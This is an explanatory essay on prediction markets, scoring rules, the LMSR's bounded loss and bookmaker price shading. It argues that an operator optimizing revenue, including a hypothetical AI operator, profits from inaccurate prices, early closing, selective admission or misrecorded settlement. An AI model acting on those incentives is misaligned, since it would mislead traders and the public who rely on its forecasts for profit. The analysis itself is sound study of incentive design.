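# Misaligned incentives when the operator of a forecasting mechanism is itself an optimizer

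## Forecasting mechanisms and the people or programs that run them

A forecasting mechanism is a set of rules that collects people's or programs' beliefs about an uncertain event and turns them into a forecast. The best-known example is the prediction market, where traders buy and sell contracts that pay a fixed sum if the event happens, and the current price serves as an estimate of its probability. The operator of a mechanism is the party that sets the prices or rules, admits participants, chooses the questions and pays out at the end. It may be a university, a bookmaker, an exchange or a computer program.

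Economists and computer scientists design forecasting mechanisms so that participants gain by revealing what they know. Their standard results don't consider the operator's incentives, yet the operator usually wants something besides a good forecast. An exchange, for example, wants to earn fees. An AI system trained to raise revenue or engagement would produce accurate forecasts only to the extent that accuracy raised revenue or engagement.

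### How four mechanisms produce a number

The simplest mechanism is a scored survey, in which the operator asks each participant for a probability, waits for the outcome and pays by a formula. A poorly chosen formula can reward participants for misreporting their beliefs. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 70% chance of rain and reports a probability r. The operator pays her r dollars if it rains and 1 − r dollars if it stays dry. Her expected payment is 0.7r + 0.3(1 − r), or 0.3 + 0.4r. This grows with r, so she does best by reporting 100% instead of the 70% she believes.

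A proper scoring rule is a payment that is highest on average when the forecaster reports her true belief. The quadratic score is one. It starts from a dollar and subtracts the square of the error, so she receives 1 − (1 − r)² if it rains and 1 − r² if it does not. Her average payment is now

0.7[1 − (1 − r)²] + 0.3[1 − r²] = 0.79 − (r − 0.7)².

A forecaster who believes an event is 70% likely earns 79 cents on average by reporting 70%. She earns 75 cents by reporting 50% or 90%, and 70 cents by reporting 100%. Whatever her belief, a false report lowers her average earnings by the squared distance between the report and the belief.

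The operator of a survey still has to combine many reports into one, for instance by averaging them. Roughgarden's Stanford lecture notes, *Prediction Markets* (2016), list this as a drawback, along with having to pay every participant separately.

In a prediction market, the traders themselves combine the forecasts by buying and selling. If a contract pays $1 when an event occurs and nothing otherwise, a trader who puts the chance at 70% expects to gain on average by buying below 70 cents and selling above it, so her trades push the price toward her belief. The Congressional Research Service's *CFTC Issues Proposed Rule Regarding Prediction Markets* (2026) explains that people commonly read a price of 60 cents in a busy market as a 60% chance.

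Most exchanges use an order book, a list of standing offers that the operator's software matches. Roughgarden gives an example from the Iowa Electronic Markets, a University of Iowa exchange where the older order sets the price. One trader offers to buy 10 contracts at up to 50 cents each, a second offers to buy 5 at up to 60, and a third offers to sell 10 at 70 or more. No trade occurs, because no buyer will pay 70. Then a fourth trader offers to sell 10 at 50. The higher bidder has priority and buys 5 contracts at 60 cents, and the first bidder buys the other 5 at 50. Roughgarden notes that a broker could instead charge the higher bidder 60 cents, pay the seller 50 and keep the difference.

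The resulting forecast is not obvious. The last trade was at 50 cents, but the best remaining bid is 50 and the lowest remaining offer is 70, so the midpoint is 60. A site could defend publishing either 50 or 60 as "the market's probability".

Order books work badly when few people trade. A lone trader, however much she knows, has nobody to trade with, so no price appears. A bookmaker solves this by taking the other side of every bet. Its odds include a margin. If two teams are evenly matched and it charges 52 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if a given team wins, it collects $1.04 for each pair of tickets and pays out $1. A reader has to remove the extra 4 cents to recover the forecast of 50%, and has to trust that the bookmaker based its odds on what it thought likely rather than on how it expected customers to bet. Such odds can still be very good forecasts. Roughgarden writes that even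 the best experts struggle to beat the Las Vegas betting markets consistently.

An automated market maker likewise stands ready to trade with anyone, but a fixed formula sets its price. One design shares a single scoring rule among all the traders. The operator posts an opening forecast, and anyone may replace the current forecast with a new one. Once the outcome is known, each participant receives the score of her own forecast minus the score of the one she replaced. Under the quadratic score, a trader who moves the forecast from 50% to 70% gains 16 cents if the event happens and pays 24 cents if it does not. If she believes 70%, she expects to gain 4 cents, and no other move would earn her more on average. An operator can present the same scheme as a market in contracts whose prices shift with each purchase. Companies that run internal markets often use Robin Hanson's logarithmic market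 scoring rule (LMSR), which uses a logarithm in place of the square.

With quadratic scoring, a trader in this scheme who moves the forecast from p to p′ earns (π − p)² − (π − p′)² on average, where π is the true probability. The trader therefore profits on average exactly when the new forecast is closer to π than the old one. A trader is informed if their belief is closer to π than the current forecast is, and uninformed otherwise.

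Who pays informed participants depends on the mechanism. The operator of a survey or an automated market maker pays them. On an order book, their profit comes from uninformed traders, and the exchange can charge both groups a fee. A bookmaker loses money to informed customers and profits from the rest, so it has a reason to keep out the people who would correct its odds.

### What the honesty results assume

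The proof that honesty pays under a shared scoring rule places conditions on participants. Roughgarden states that each must trade only once, in a fixed order, or must ignore how her trade affects later ones. Otherwise, a participant can profit by bluffing. Suppose a contract pays a dollar if two fair coins both land heads, and the forecast opens at 25%. Alice has seen the first coin, which is tails, and Bob has seen the second. If Alice were honest, she would move the forecast to 0% and earn about 6 cents under the quadratic score. Instead, she moves it to 50%, and Bob believes her. If his coin is heads, he moves the forecast to 100%, and Alice then moves it to 0% and collects a dollar, for a net gain of 81 cents. If his coin is tails, her bluff costs her 19 cents. On average, she makes 31 cents by bluffing.

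The definition of the mechanism requires the operator to keep the rule fixed, record the outcome that occurred and pay what the rule prescribes. If the operator fails to do any of these, the algebra changes. Suppose the earlier forecaster, who believes there is a 70% chance of rain, expects the operator to record one rainy day in ten as dry. The chance that she is paid for rain is now 63%, so 63% is her best report. The scoring rule still works, but it now elicits her belief about what the operator will record rather than her belief about the weather.

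A fee harms the forecast less visibly, without anyone breaking a rule. If a trader expects to earn 4 cents by correcting the forecast from 50% to 70%, but the operator charges her 5 cents, she won't trade and the forecast will stay at 50%.

US law leaves much of the work of approving and policing contracts to the operator. According to a March 2026 notice in the Federal Register from the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American derivatives exchanges, an exchange may list a new contract by certifying to the CFTC, as little as one business day before the listing, that the contract complies with the law. The same exchange must then enforce the contract's terms and watch its own traders for manipulation. Exchanges listed about five new event contracts a year between 2006 and 2020, according to the Congressional Research Service, and about 1,600 in 2025.

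The operator's powers come under five heads.

| Power | What the operator decides | How the forecast can suffer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Price | The odds, or the formula behind them | The posted price departs from the operator's own best estimate |
| Fees and liquidity | The charge for a trade, and how much money it takes to move the price | Small corrections stop being worth the cost |
| Own trades | Whether it, or a firm with the same owner, trades on its market | Outsiders trade less against a rival that may know more about their orders |
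| Admission and promotion | Who may trade and how much, and which questions it lists and advertises | Informed traders stay out, or useful questions draw no traders |
| Settlement | Which outcome counts as having occurred | Traders forecast the ruling instead of the event |

A bookmaker has all five powers. An exchange with an order book does not set the price directly, but it can use the other four to influence the people who do.

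### Accuracy, revenue and engagement

Accuracy has two parts, calibration and informativeness. A forecaster is calibrated if events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and the same holds for every other probability it uses. A forecaster is informative if its probabilities separate the cases where the event happens from the cases where it does not. A forecaster can be calibrated without being informative. In a town where it rains on 30 days in 100, somebody who forecasts 30% every day is perfectly calibrated but does not distinguish wet days from dry ones. A second forecaster gives 60% on 40 of those days, of which 24 are wet, and 10% on the other 60, of which 6 are wet. She is also calibrated, and her forecasts are far more useful. Under the quadratic score, she earns an average of 85 cents a day, compared with 79 cents for the first forecaster.

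Both properties can be judged only over many questions. The Iowa market gave Hillary Clinton an 80% chance in 2016, and her loss alone doesn't show that the market was miscalibrated, because a calibrated forecaster's 80% predictions are wrong one time in five. Favourable evidence is often thin too. Roughgarden reports that an internal market at Hewlett-Packard beat the company's experts at predicting printer sales in six of eight cases.

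The Iowa exchange is non-profit, exists for research and limits each trader to $500, so its operator has little to gain from anything but the forecast. A commercial exchange earns roughly its fee times its trading volume. Fees, volume and engagement (how often people come back and how long they stay) do not measure accuracy.

Commercial operators will therefore tend to build whatever draws volume. In *Most Americans oppose election betting*, Sataua (2026) quotes the industry analyst Dustin Gouker, who says sports outsell elections because games are frequent and their odds can move within minutes. In *What We Learned About Prediction Markets From Robinhood’s Q3 Earnings*, Gouker (2026) put third-quarter trading at Kalshi, the largest prediction market, at about $142 billion. About $68 billion of that involved parlays, bets that pay only if several things all happen. Parlays may be entertaining,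 but people outside the bet seem to have little use for the probability that three particular teams all win on Sunday.

Gouker and Ramsey (2026), in *The Moat For Prediction Markets Is Trading, Not Pricing*, argue that better prices do not win customers. Marketing, ease of use and bonuses won customers in sports betting. DraftKings and FanDuel have dominated the American market despite often offering worse prices than Betfair, which remains fairly small. This is an argument by analogy, and a good price for a bettor is not quite the same as an accurate one. Still, if most customers do not notice a few cents, they will not punish an operator whose prices are a few cents off.

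One counterargument is that a reputation for accuracy can bring in money, because it makes an exchange's prices worth quoting. Kalshi has clearly recognized this. In July 2026 it opened a midterm election hub that offered traders' bets as a guide to the results, as CBS News' *Kalshi debuts a midterm election hub that relies on real-money bets* reported. But an exchange's reputation depends on the questions that outsiders check, and those make up a small part of the business.

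### The markets in 2026

Radde's *Prediction markets’ trading volume doubled between May and July* (2026), a Pew Research Center analysis, found that monthly trading on Kalshi and its main rival, Polymarket, rose from $26 billion in May to $53 billion in July. The venture capital firm a16z put October trading across the industry at $123.6 billion, according to Basis Desk's *Prediction Markets Hit Record $123.6B October Volume* (2026). Sataua explains that Pew counts each contract at the $1 it might pay, not at what the buyer spent, so a contract bought for 5 cents adds a full dollar. DefiLlama's *Are Prediction Markets Still Hot?* gives only $19 billion for the same two companies in July, and a different counting method may account for much of the gap. Revenue is a more reliable guide than trading volume to the operator's stake. Polymarket told CNBC in November that its revenue was running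 at more than $1.8 billion a year, according to EconoTimes' *Polymarket Reports a $1.8 Billion Revenue Pace as U.S. Trading Climbs* (2026).

Elections make up a small share of trading on these markets, though they are where the public most often sees the prices. Radde (2026), in *How the 2026 Midterms Played Out on Kalshi and Polymarket*, counted $2.7 billion of trading on the midterms over the whole cycle, against $8.5 billion on the 2024 elections. According to the Congressional Research Service, sports reportedly make up more than 85% of Kalshi's volume.

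People rely on the election prices anyway. CBS News added Kalshi's live prices to its midterm coverage, alongside its own polls, and CNN and CNBC have similar deals. Kalshi is also CBS's "prediction market sponsor" (Zhang, 2026, *CBS Touts Integration of Kalshi, Their “Prediction Market Sponsor,” Into Election Coverage*), so the network takes money from the company whose prices it reports. In its Federal Register notice, the CFTC also describes prediction markets as "information aggregation vehicles".

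Some of these prices come from very few traders. Sataua cites an August analysis by the Anti-Corruption Data Collective, a nonprofit, of the 2026 congressional markets on Polymarket's global platform. In 80% of them, fewer than 100 accounts had traded, and the top 1% of accounts made up 68% of the volume. A few informed traders can be enough to set a good price, but in a market that small, an operator's choice of fees, or of whom to admit, could determine the number that appears on television.

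AI already does a little of the operator's work. Opinion, a cryptocurrency-based platform, uses a group of AI agents to settle questions about economic data, according to Dune's *Prediction Markets*, which covers the period up to November 2025. Settling questions is a real power, the last in the table, but these agents have it only over a narrow and fairly clear-cut class of questions. Other AI agents take part in markets without running them. *Public brings AI trading agents to prediction markets with Kalshi tie-up* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that the investing app Public now lets customers use AI agents to trade event contracts for them.

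Most of the evidence on how operators behave comes from companies with human managers, such as Kalshi and Polymarket. How far it applies to an AI operator depends on why the managers acted as they did. If they made a choice because the fee schedule or betting margin made it profitable, an AI trained to increase the same revenue would have the same incentive. There is less reason to expect an AI to show restraint that came from managers' fear of prosecution or embarrassment.

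## Bounded-loss market makers and the cost of accuracy

An automated market maker pays informed traders with its operator's money, so the operator needs to know how much it could lose. Under Hanson's logarithmic market scoring rule (LMSR), anyone can calculate the maximum loss before trading opens. The actual loss is proportional to how much the traders improve the forecast, so an operator with no other income earns most when its market ends up wrong.

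### The formula

Suppose that exactly one of n outcomes will occur. The market maker sells shares in each, and a share pays $1 if its outcome occurs and nothing otherwise. Write sᵢ for the number of shares in outcome i that traders hold, and s for the whole list. The LMSR's cost function is

C(s) = b ln[exp(s₁/b) + exp(s₂/b) + … + exp(sₙ/b)],

where exp(x) means e to the power x, ln is the natural logarithm, and b is the liquidity parameter, a positive number that the operator picks.

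A trader whose order changes the list from s to s′ pays C(s′) − C(s). If this amount is negative, she is selling shares back and receives the money. The charge depends only on the totals before and after, so she pays the same whether she buys 100 shares at once or one at a time. Abernethy, Chen and Vaughan (2010), in *An Optimization-Based Framework for Automated Market-Making*, call this path independence and prove that every market maker with this property has a cost function.

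The price of outcome i is the cost per share of a tiny purchase, which is the derivative of C with respect to sᵢ:

pᵢ = exp(sᵢ/b) / [exp(s₁/b) + … + exp(sₙ/b)].

These prices are all positive and add up to 1, so they form a probability forecast. *A New Understanding of Prediction Markets Via No-Regret Learning* (Chen and Vaughan, 2010) explains that any other sum would let a trader make a certain profit. If the prices added up to 95 cents, she could buy the same small number of shares in every outcome and collect more than she paid, whatever happened. If they added up to $1.05, she could profit by selling those shares instead.

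In a yes-or-no market with b = 100, counted in dollars, both prices start at 50 cents. A trader who believes that Yes has an 80% chance buys Yes shares until the price reaches 80 cents, at which point she holds 138.6 shares (100 × ln 4). She pays 100 ln 5 − 100 ln 2, or $91.63, about 66 cents a share. She stops because the next share would cost more than the 80 cents she thinks it is worth. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (2026), an experiment in which AI traders used an LMSR market, calls this stopping point the "myopically optimal price". Stopping there is best for a trader who cares only about her average profit and ignores later rounds.

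With b = 10, the same trader could raise the price to 80 cents by buying 13.9 shares for $9.16. Moving the price in the smaller market takes a tenth as much money, and correcting it earns a tenth as much profit.

### The most the operator can lose

The market opens with no shares sold. Every exponential in the cost function is then 1, so C starts at b ln n. By the close, traders have paid C(s) − b ln n in total. If outcome i occurs, the market maker owes them sᵢ dollars, and its loss is

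sᵢ − C(s) + b ln n.

The sum inside C(s) contains exp(sᵢ/b) and other positive terms, so C(s) is greater than b ln[exp(sᵢ/b)], which equals sᵢ. The first two terms of the loss therefore add up to less than zero, and the loss is less than b ln n.

This proof assumes nothing about the traders, so the bound holds however well informed they are, however often they trade, and even if they lie or collude. With b = 100, the sponsor can lose at most $69.31 in a market with two outcomes and $230.26 in one with ten. A sponsor who sets that sum aside can always pay the winners.

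### Other formulas with the same guarantee

Hanson's formula is one of many with bounded loss. Abernethy and colleagues started instead from what a reasonable market maker should do. Besides path independence, they required four things:

- Every security has a well-defined current price.
- Buying a bundle of securities never makes that bundle cheaper.
- No bundle earns a profit in every outcome.
- Traders can move the prices to match any belief.

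They proved that the cost function must then be convex, or curve upward, and that the possible prices are exactly the weighted averages of the possible payoffs. When each outcome has a share that pays $1 if it occurs, these averages are the probability distributions over the outcomes.

Any such cost function can be written as

C(s) = the maximum over x of [x·s − R(x)],

where x ranges over the possible price lists, x·s is the value of all the shares at those prices, and R is a convex function called the conjugate of C. The x that achieves the maximum is the current price list. Heavy buying of Yes makes x·s favour a high price for Yes, while R acts as a penalty that holds the price back.

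The conjugate R also bounds the market maker's loss, which can never exceed the highest value of R at any actual payoff minus its lowest value at any price. For the LMSR, R(x) is b times the sum of xᵢ ln xᵢ. It equals zero when one outcome has probability 1 and −b ln n when all n outcomes are equally likely, so the bound is again b ln n.

The general form is useful when there are too many outcomes to list. Abernethy and colleagues give the example of a satellite that will fall somewhere on Earth. An LMSR with one share for each landing site would have a loss limit of b ln n, which grows without bound as the sites get smaller. They instead design a market with a quadratic R and three securities, one for each coordinate of the landing point. Its worst loss is a constant that the operator chooses, even though there are infinitely many landing points.

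The requirement that traders be able to move the price to match any belief protects the operator from unlimited loss. Suppose the operator capped the price of Yes at 95 cents but went on selling. Once Yes became certain, traders would make at least 5 cents on every share and could buy as many as they wanted. Abernethy and colleagues prove more generally that the worst-case loss is infinite if the permitted prices leave out any possible payoff.

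Chen and Pennock (2007), in *A Utility Framework for Bounded-Loss Market Makers*, derive a loss bound in another way. Their market maker assigns a probability to each outcome and has a utility function u, which measures how much it values a given amount of money. It sets prices so that a small trade leaves its expected utility unchanged. They prove that its loss is bounded if and only if u is either undefined below some level of wealth, so the market maker can never go below that level, or bounded above but not below.

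The second case limits losses because a market maker facing ruin in one outcome would need enormous utility in the others to compensate, and its utility has a ceiling. A market maker that values every dollar equally meets neither condition. If it believed that Yes had a 50% chance, it would sell Yes at 50 cents forever. The LMSR belongs to the second case. It assigns equal probability to every outcome and has the utility function u(m) = −exp(−m/b), which never rises above zero but falls without limit as the market maker loses money.

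Chen and Pennock point out that such a market maker "does not maximize his expected utility"; his expected utility stays at its starting level. The theorems describe a program that follows its pricing rule even when another price would earn more, and they do not show why a profit-seeking operator would choose to run that program.

A market maker whose prices are hard to move must risk a loss, whatever formula it uses. At b = 100, one share moves the LMSR's price by at most a quarter of a cent. Chen and Pennock's lower bound implies that any two-outcome market maker with a smooth, symmetric cost function, and a price that never moves more than that per share, must risk losing at least $50. The LMSR's worst-case loss is $69.31, which isn't far above that minimum.

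### What a better forecast costs

The bound gives only the worst case. To find the loss in every other case, take the logarithm of the price formula, which gives b ln pᵢ = sᵢ − C(s). The number of shares in any outcome is therefore C(s) + b ln pᵢ. Now let p0 be the opening price, pT the closing price and ω the outcome that occurs. The operator pays $1 for each share of ω that traders have bought and keeps the rise in C. The C terms cancel, leaving

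loss = b[ln pT(ω) − ln p0(ω)].

A forecast's log score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome. Like the quadratic score, it is a proper scoring rule. The operator's loss is thus b times the improvement in log score between the opening and the close. *LOPMM* (Moshrefi, Rana and Viswanath, 2026) uses this identity to measure the cost of running markets in parlays.

The operator's profit or loss depends only on the opening price, the closing price and the outcome. Suppose a confused trader pushes Yes from 50 cents down to 30, an informed trader then raises it to 80, and Yes occurs. The confused trader loses $51.08 and the informed trader gains $98.08. The operator loses the difference, $47.00, as it would have if the price had gone straight to 80. The confused trader's money went to the trader who corrected the mistake. Without fees, an LMSR operator earns nothing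 from trading volume and profits only from errors still in the price when trading stops.

Averaging over outcomes requires a measure of how far a forecast p is from the true probabilities π. Relative entropy is the usual one:

D(π‖p) = the sum over outcomes of πᵢ ln(πᵢ/pᵢ).

It is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. The operator's average loss is then

b[D(π‖p0) − D(π‖pT)],

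or b times the distance that the traders have closed between the forecast and the truth. Chen, Dimitrov and colleagues (2009), in *Gaming Prediction Markets*, give the trader's side of the same account. A trader who moves the price to her own belief expects to earn b times the relative entropy between that belief and the price she found.

In the earlier market with b = 100, which opens at 50 cents and closes at 80, the operator loses $47.00 if Yes occurs. If No occurs, it keeps the $91.63 that traders paid. If the traders were right and Yes had an 80% chance, the operator's average loss is 0.8 × 47.00 − 0.2 × 91.63, or $19.27. If they were wrong and the chance was still 50%, the operator gains $22.31 on average. Its loss approaches the limit of $69.31 only if the closing price of the actual outcome approaches a dollar.

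The table gives the operator's average result for other closing prices in the same market.

| Closing price of Yes | If the true chance is 80% | If the true chance is 50% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 cents | gains $63.9 | gains $22.3 |
| 50 cents | breaks even | breaks even |
| 65 cents | loses $13.9 | gains $4.7 |
| 80 cents | loses $19.3 | gains $22.3 |
| 95 cents | loses $5.3 | gains $83.0 |
| 99 cents | loses $23.6 less than nothing: a gain of $23.6 | gains $161.4 |

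When the true chance is 80%, the operator loses the most on average if the market closes at exactly 80 cents. If overconfident traders pushed the price to 99 cents, the operator would gain $23.60 on average. Its possible gains have no upper limit, because traders can push the closing price of the actual outcome arbitrarily close to zero.

Abernethy and colleagues derive a similar expression for their whole family of market makers, so the result is not specific to the logarithm. In their expression, the loss bound shrinks as the final prices move away from the actual payoff. They remark that the market maker will pay more when its final price is a good estimate.

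Suppose an operator opens every question at 50% and its closing prices are calibrated. Moshrefi and colleagues show that if the closing prices are the true probabilities, the operator's average loss is b times the relative entropy between the closing and opening prices, which is never negative. Without fees or a sponsor, a calibrated operator can therefore at best break even, and only if its prices never move.

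The operator's interest favours accuracy in one choice, the opening price. *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* (Hanson, 2007) shows that whoever funds the market minimizes their expected payments by opening it at their own honest forecast. The funder pays traders for improving on the opening price's log score, so a higher opening score leaves less improvement to pay for. This assumes that the opening price doesn't affect the final price.

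Suppose the operator believes that an event has a 5% chance and expects traders to discover the answer before the close. Opening at 50% would cost it $69.31 whatever happened. Opening at 5% would cost $19.85 on average, but $299.57 if the event occurred. An honest opening therefore lowers the average loss but more than quadruples the worst loss, so a cautious operator might prefer to open closer to 50%.

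### Why sponsors accept the loss

In *Combinatorial Information Market Design*, Hanson (2003) proposed the subsidy partly to help the lone informed trader, who finds nobody to trade with on an order book. Even when other traders are present, they may refuse to trade. Chen, Dimitrov and colleagues cite the "no-trade theorems", which apply when rational traders start from the same beliefs and one trader's gain is another's loss. An offer to buy Yes at 60 cents suggests that the buyer knows something, so a sensible seller withdraws. Trade still happens in real markets partly because some people trade for fun or by mistake. A market maker that expects to lose money also makes trade possible, because its losses allow the traders as a group to come out ahead.

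Chen and Pennock describe the loss as the cost of gathering information, and they give the example of a policymaker who wants to know how likely an outbreak of avian flu is. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose preparing for an outbreak costs $1,000 and an outbreak without preparation costs $3,000. At a 50% chance of an outbreak, she should prepare. Suppose she runs the market with b = 100, and its calibrated closing price is equally likely to be 80 cents or 20 cents. At 80 cents she prepares and spends $1,000. At 20 cents she doesn't prepare, and her average cost is $600. The market therefore reduces her average cost by $200, from $1,000 to $800, while losing $19.27 on average.

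An LMSR sponsor pays only for the total improvement in the forecast, so the cost does not depend on how many people take part, as it does with a survey.

The policymaker gains because she uses the forecast. An operator judged only on the market's accounts records the $19.27 loss and none of the $200 benefit. An AI trained to maximize those accounts would be in the same position, unless somebody added a payment for accuracy large enough to offset the loss.

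Sponsors can also pay for the same information several times, a problem Moshrefi and colleagues examine in parlays. If an operator runs a separate LMSR for every combination of one or more of ten yes-or-no events, it has 1,023 markets. With b = 100, their maximum losses add up to about $355,000. A single LMSR covering all ten events would have a maximum loss of $693, but computing its prices becomes impractical as the number of events grows.

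Moshrefi and colleagues therefore designed a market maker that passes information from simple bets to the combinations that contain them. They replayed Kalshi's recorded trades from 83 basketball games through this design and through separate markets. The separate markets lost $174,050 in total, while the new design earned $31. The replay keeps the trades fixed, though real traders might have behaved differently at different prices. Still, much of the cost of separate markets seems to come from buying the same information repeatedly.

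Large exchanges mostly avoid this loss. Moshrefi and colleagues note that federal regulation bars Kalshi and Polymarket from taking either side of a trade, so outside firms take the other side of parlays. The loss identity therefore applies to an operator that is the traders' counterparty, such as a company running an internal LMSR market, but not to an exchange that earns its revenue from fees.

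### What the guarantee covers

Because the market maker's loss is bounded, an operator that has set aside b ln n can pay every winner in a market that opened at equal prices. The cost function also sets the price of each order, which any trader who knows the formula and the current share totals can calculate. An operator that follows the formula cannot quote a worse price to a customer it dislikes.

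The formula also rules out risk-free profits, though this protects the traders more than the operator. Abernethy and colleagues show that a market maker can let its prices add up to more than a dollar without raising its worst-case loss, and explain that other traders pay for any resulting risk-free profit. An operator interested only in its own safety could therefore allow such profits.

The guarantee does not cover the quality of the forecast. Chen, Dimitrov and colleagues studied when traders in an LMSR do best by betting honestly, and found that it depends on how their information is related. Suppose several customers have each bought a product from a batch of unknown quality, and each knows whether their own broke. If the quality of the batch were known, learning that one product broke would not help predict whether another did. In such cases, honest betting is the only equilibrium,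 meaning the only set of strategies from which no trader gains by deviating. When traders hold unrelated pieces of information that together determine the outcome, like the two coins in the earlier bluffing example, honest betting is not an equilibrium. The operator's loss is limited in both cases, and a bluff that remains uncorrected when the market closes can even earn the operator money.

The limit on a market maker's total loss does not determine when the money is spent. Moallemi, Robinson and Zhu (2026) observe in *Uniform-Loss Automated Market Making for Prediction Markets* that earlier work treated the subsidy as a single total and left open how it is spread over prices and time. They design market makers that lose a constant share of the value of their funds at every price, given an assumed pattern of price movements, and show how to adjust liquidity to follow a planned schedule of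 losses. A sponsor could use this to reserve some of the reward for traders who bring late news, but an operator that wanted to save money could presumably use it to offer little reward when the best information was due.

The cost function fixes the charge for each trade but not the closing time, which matters for a similar reason. If traders have wrongly moved the price from 50 to 80 cents, the operator in the example gains $22.31 on average by closing the market there. If it waits and informed traders bring the price back to 50, it gains nothing.

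An operator can follow the cost function exactly and still change b between markets to raise revenue, trade on its own account, or turn away customers who tend to be right. It may also decide which outcome occurred. When Yes is at 80 cents, traders hold 138.63 Yes shares, so the operator is $138.63 better off if it records No, which is twice the most it could lose by paying honestly.

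## Setting prices for profit

Unlike an operator that adopts a cost function, a bookmaker can set any price, and so can a program if its owner allows it. Readers use these prices as a forecast, but the prices also affect which bets customers make and how much the operator earns on them. The most profitable price often differs noticeably from the operator's best estimate. Posting such a price to earn more is called shading.

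### Quotes for traders who disagree

*Rational Market Making with Probabilistic Knowledge* (Othman and Sandholm, 2012) works out the best prices for an operator without competitors. The operator deals in a contract that pays $1 if an event occurs, and it knows the event's probability, π. It quotes each arriving trader a bid, at which it will buy one contract, and an ask, at which it will sell one. The trader sells if her own belief is below the bid, buys if it is above the ask, and otherwise leaves. She learns nothing from the quotes and never comes back.

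Let F(x) be the share of traders whose belief is below x. The operator buys with probability F(bid) and then gains π − bid on average. It sells with probability 1 − F(ask) and then gains ask − π. It therefore chooses the two quotes to maximize

F(bid)(π − bid) + [1 − F(ask)](ask − π).

In the paper's main example, the operator believes the event has a 60% chance, while the traders' beliefs follow a bell curve around 50% with a standard deviation of 5 points. The best bid is 52 cents and the best ask is 62. A reader who takes the midpoint as the forecast sees 57%.

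The operator bids low because most of these traders think the contract is worth about 50 cents. At a bid of 52, about 63% of them sell, and the operator gains about 8 cents per contract. At 59, about 96% would sell, but the operator would gain only 1 cent per contract. In total, the operator earns about 5.3 cents per arriving trader with the best quotes, compared with 1 cent with quotes of 59 and 61.

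Fewer than one trader in a hundred buys at the ask, so nearly all trades take place at 52 cents. A site that published the last trade price would usually show 8 points below the operator's belief, compared with 3 points below for the midpoint. The operator could correct the midpoint to 60 by raising its ask to 68 cents, which would reduce its profit by less than a fiftieth of a cent per trader. Almost every seller would still receive 52 cents.

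If the operator had agreed with the traders that the chance was 50%, its best quotes would have been about 46 and 54, and the midpoint would have been exactly right. In this model, the midpoint is wrong only when the operator knows something that the average trader doesn't, which is when the operator's forecast would be most useful.

Othman and Sandholm prove that an operator interested only in its average profit never bids above its own belief or asks below it. A reader who knew the operator had this goal could still infer from a bid of 52 and an ask of 62 that its belief lay between them.

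### Selling below one's own estimate

That inference fails if the operator is risk-averse. Othman and Sandholm's second operator follows the Kelly criterion, maximizing the average logarithm of its final wealth, so a loss that takes it close to ruin counts very heavily. In the example, it starts with $25 and deals with 50 traders in turn.

The quotes that maximize average profit would be dangerous for the operator. At 52 cents, it would buy about 31 contracts and spend around $16 of its $25, with a 40% chance of losing everything it spent. Its average log wealth would be lower than if it had never traded.

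The operator does better by matching sellers with buyers. Suppose it believes a contract is worth 60 cents, and it buys one at 47 cents and sells another at 53. It keeps 6 cents whatever happens, even though it sold for less than it believes the contract is worth. To attract both sides, it has to set its early quotes around the traders' average belief of 50%. The first trader is then only about twice as likely to sell as to buy.

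As fewer traders remain, the chance of finding a match falls. If the operator still holds no contracts, it raises its quotes toward the prices that suit its own belief, and the last trader is about 87 times more likely to sell than to buy. But an operator that has already bought many contracts is more exposed to the event, so it lowers its quotes to avoid buying more. In one simulated run, these two pressures roughly cancelled, and the ask stayed below 60 cents for all 50 traders. Throughout the run, the operator was offering to sell at a price it expected to lose money on.

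This behaviour fades as the operator's wealth grows relative to the size of each bet. A large exchange's AI dealer, trained to raise average revenue, would probably resemble the first operator. One with a small fund and a heavy penalty for losing it might resemble the second, and its quotes would then reflect its customers' beliefs more than its own.

### What bookmakers gain from bettors' preferences

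Othman and Sandholm assume that the operator knows more than its customers and knows how they will respond to a price. *How Do Markets Function?* (Levitt, 2002) argues that American football bookmakers come close to meeting both conditions. The usual bet is against a point spread. If the bookmaker favours a team by 3 points, a bet on that team wins only if the team wins by more than 3. Both sides of the bet pay the same amount, so readers naturally take the spread as the bookmaker's estimate of the margin that gives each side an equal chance of winning the bet.

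A common account of bookmaking holds that the bookmaker sets the spread to attract equal money on both teams, so that the losers pay the winners and it keeps the commission. Levitt compares this with deliberate shading. Let p be the probability that the favourite beats the spread, f the share of money bet on the favourite and v the commission, which only losing bettors pay. The bookmaker's average profit per unit bet is

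(2 + v)(f + p − 2pf) − 1.

If either p or f is one half, the profit is v/2. A bookmaker can therefore earn its commission by forecasting either the game or the bettors well. If it forecasts both well, it can earn more by setting the price so that the popular side wins slightly less than half the time.

Suppose that v is 0.1, so a bettor risks 110 to win 100, and that 60% of the money would go to the favourite at a fair spread. Raising the spread lowers p, the favourite's chance of covering it, and leads some bettors to switch to the underdog. If the favourite's share of the money is f = 0.60 + 2.5(p − 0.5), it falls by 2.5 percentage points for each point that p falls.

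| Chance that the favourite beats the spread | Share bet on the favourite | Bookmaker's profit per unit | Average result of a unit bet on the underdog |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 60% | 0.050 | loses 0.050 |
| 48% | 55% | 0.054 | loses 0.008 |
| 46% | 50% | 0.050 | gains 0.034 |

The most profitable choice for the bookmaker is 48%, halfway between the fair spread and the one that balances the money. It raises the bookmaker's profit by about 8% and makes the forecast wrong by two percentage points. Balancing the money would earn the bookmaker no more than a fair spread, and anyone who always backed the underdog would make a profit.

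Levitt's data come from a contest on a betting website during the 2001–02 National Football League (NFL) season. The 285 entrants each paid $250 and picked five games a week against the spread, for 19,770 picks in all. In the median game, almost two-thirds of the picks were on one team. Favourites attracted 60.6% of picks overall and 68.2% in games where they played away. A bookmaker that wanted equal money on both sides could easily have predicted much of this imbalance and moved the spread to remove it.

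Game results support this. Over 21 seasons and nearly 4,800 games, favourites beat the spread 48.2% of the time, and away favourites 46.7%. Levitt estimated that bettors with the contest's preferences would win 49.45% of their bets, which would raise the bookmaker's gross margin from 5.0% to 6.16%. This 23% increase is within the 20% to 30% range he gives for the effect of shading. The added risk is small, because a bookmaker that takes many independent positions rarely loses on all of them. He calculated that the bookmaker would lose money in fewer than one season in a hundred.

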